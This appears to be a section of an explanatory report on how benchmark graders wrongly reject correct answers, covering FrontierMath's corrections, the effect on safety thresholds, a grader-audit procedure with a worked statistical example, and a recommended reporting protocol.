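Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of difficult questions written by experts. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organisation, found about 29% of the benchmark's biology and chemistry answers to be incorrect or misleading. If the grader rejected a correct answer to each of those questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 71% on that part of the exam. The benchmark's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its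 accuracy fully.

Scores in formal mathematics can also be misleading, even when the checker for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, makes no mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that found some statements no one could prove, probably because of mistakes in translating the original problems. Every model fails these problems, but the failures aren't false rejections because no correct proof exists.

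#### The correction of FrontierMath

In FrontierMath, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks the result. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark, but when Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, it found errors in about one problem in 20.

An AI-assisted review later found far more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June, after human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

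Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used a low early estimate that errors affected 10% of problems, and concluded that another 20% were likely out of reach. With errors in 42% of problems, mistakes in the benchmark could account for the entire 30%.

#### How many of the errors rejected correct answers

Epoch AI does not break down the 147 problems by type of error, so the share that caused correct answers to be rejected is unknown. Its record of three earlier fixes, from January 2026, shows why it would be wrong to count all 147 as causing false rejections.

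The first case involved a faulty grader for a problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI graded the saved answers again and found that the grader had rejected correct solutions from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2.

In the second case, the statement of another Tier 4 problem contained a mistake. Epoch AI corrected it and reran the problem on every model that had scored over 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Their earlier answers may not have been correct for either wording, so this case may not have involved any false rejections. The mistake still affected the scores, and each of the 48 private Tier 4 problems was worth about two percentage points.

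The third case was a public problem that was also misstated. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but Epoch AI had intended a different answer. Rejecting the models' answers was a false rejection if the written question is the standard, which seems fair because the models couldn't see any other version.

Changes in the scores give indirect evidence about the remaining errors. Scores on the corrected benchmark are higher across the board, but the ranking of models is similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, concludes from this that the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Its main example is GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4% to 72.5%.

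A higher score on a corrected benchmark does not by itself show that the original grader rejected correct solutions. Scores also rise when the corrections remove problems that nobody could solve, or clarify an ambiguous problem so that a model can solve it for the first time. Neither change means that the model had given a correct answer before.

Something other than the corrections may also have raised GPT-5.5's score. It solved 17 of the 48 private problems at first (35.4%) and about 30 of the 41 that remain (72.5%). That is at least a dozen more, but Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4. Corrections could explain nearly all of the rise only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved almost all of them afterwards. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives an even higher corrected score of about 75%. Chance or different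 test settings probably contributed. Digital Applied acknowledges that the figures come from different dates and that some have wide margins of error.

### Decisions that depend on a threshold

When a company uses evaluation scores to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, a score lowered by false rejections can delay those safeguards.

In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI says that accurate measurements matter for deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they require. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can distort research priorities and misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use. It doesn't say that a faulty benchmark has changed a particular decision.

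Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete 85% of a set of hacking tasks. Model B's true accuracy is 92%, so it should get the safeguards, but the company would treat it as below the threshold because its observed score is 82.8%. Benchmarks of hacking ability can have much larger errors. On the V8 tasks in SEC-bench Pro, the strict rule credited GPT-5.5 with 18 of its 49 successes.

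If the error rates are known, the company can convert the threshold into an observed score:

adjusted threshold = FAR + J × threshold

With an FRR of 10% and an FAR of zero, the threshold falls from 85% to 76.5%. If FRR is uncertain, a cautious company would use the highest plausible value, which lowers the threshold further. The lower threshold leads to some unnecessary safeguards, but it makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous model. In an evaluation where a high score means safe behavior, false rejections instead make the model look less safe than it is.

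Correcting a benchmark can also make a model's abilities seem to jump. Someone who compared GPT-5.5's two FrontierMath scores without checking the benchmark version could mistake the correction for rapid progress. A threshold based on the old version would need recalculating.

### How to audit a grader

An audit should start with the checks that need the least human judgement:

1. **Run the reference solution.** Submit it in the format that models have to use, and run it more than once in case the result varies. If the grader rejects it, either the reference or the grader is wrong. This also finds missing files, time limits that are too short, and parsing errors.
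2. **Try several independent correct solutions.** Ask people who haven't seen the reference to solve the task, or rewrite a correct answer in ways that preserve its meaning. If a grader rejects 30% of the correct approaches to a task, one independent solution has a 30% chance of exposing the problem, and five have an 83% chance.
3. **Read the failures of strong models.** Begin with tasks that every strong model fails, and with questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the project's code, so they could tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from nearby files.
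4. **Have people judge a random sample of rejections.** Sample each model separately, and hide which model wrote each answer. OpenAI's reviewers formed their own opinion of a task before they read the automated analysis, which makes them less likely to repeat its mistakes.
5. **Report an interval.** Give the estimated error rate or corrected score with a range that reflects the size of the sample.

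Only the random sample in the fourth step can be used to estimate FRR, because the third step deliberately looks where errors are likely.

#### A worked example

Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions, and the grader accepts no wrong answers. It rejects 138 of A's answers and 172 of B's. Reviewers judge 60 rejections from each model. The estimated accuracy is

observed score + (1 − observed score) × share of sampled rejections that were correct

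| Model | Observed score | Correct answers among 60 rejections | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.2% | 8 | 88.0% | 87.2% to 89.5% |
| B | 82.8% | 32 | 92.0% | 89.8% to 94.0% |

Model B again ranks first in the estimates, and the intervals don't overlap. They are Wilson intervals, which Xin also uses and which still work when reviewers find few errors or none. For example, if all 60 sampled rejections were justified, the interval for the share of mistaken rejections would run from 0% to 6%, so the audit couldn't rule out a few errors.

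These intervals cover only the uncertainty from judging a sample of the rejections, not the variation between different sets of 1,000 questions. If the grader might also accept wrong answers, reviewers need to sample its acceptances too. If several rejections come from the same faulty task, the interval should be wider, because they provide less information than the same number from different tasks.

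### What to report

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol because papers rarely describe a grader in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Its name, version, extraction settings and coverage; how finely it judges a response and how long its output can be; the grader used for evaluation, listed separately |
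| Grading errors | FRR and FAR, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; the pattern of errors, with the two kinds tested separately; tests of model graders with deceptive answers; the share of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward alongside the training reward; the final and best versions of the policy; success in several attempts as well as one; variation between runs; no reliance on the randomness of the policy's outputs as a sign that training is healthy |
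| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for memorisation; results by problem and category |
| Training without answer keys | How often the rewards match the true answers, as well as how often the generated labels do |
| Data and release | Checked answer keys; training examples from other models filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

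Much of the protocol is for studies of training. A benchmark that compares finished models needs less of it, but should report the false rejection rate (FRR) and false acceptance rate (FAR) for each model, because a rate averaged across models would not show that grader errors had erased model B's lead.

Researchers should name the evaluation grader separately because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, the same training method gets different scores in papers that use different evaluation graders. They should also keep the models' full outputs, not just the verdicts, so they can correct a faulty grader's scores, as Epoch AI did.

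### Human and automated grading

Having people grade every answer would avoid many false rejections, but it is slow. If each judgement took 16 minutes, as in the review of security patches from Codex and Kumushi, checking the 120 sampled rejections in the worked example would take 32 hours. Checking all 2,000 answers would take 533 hours, and reviewers would have to repeat the work for every new model.

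Human judgement isn't always more accurate, either. Expert reviewers missed most of the errors in FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers agreed with the agent-assisted review on the type of flaw in 74% of the cases the agents had flagged.

Automated checks can search a whole benchmark for likely errors at a much lower cost than people can. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that repaired nine of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60, though those tasks had accepted wrong code rather than rejecting correct code. People are most useful for judging the suspicious cases and a random sample of the rest. Correcting a faulty answer key or test improves the scores of every model evaluated afterwards, whereas overturning a single verdict helps only one model.
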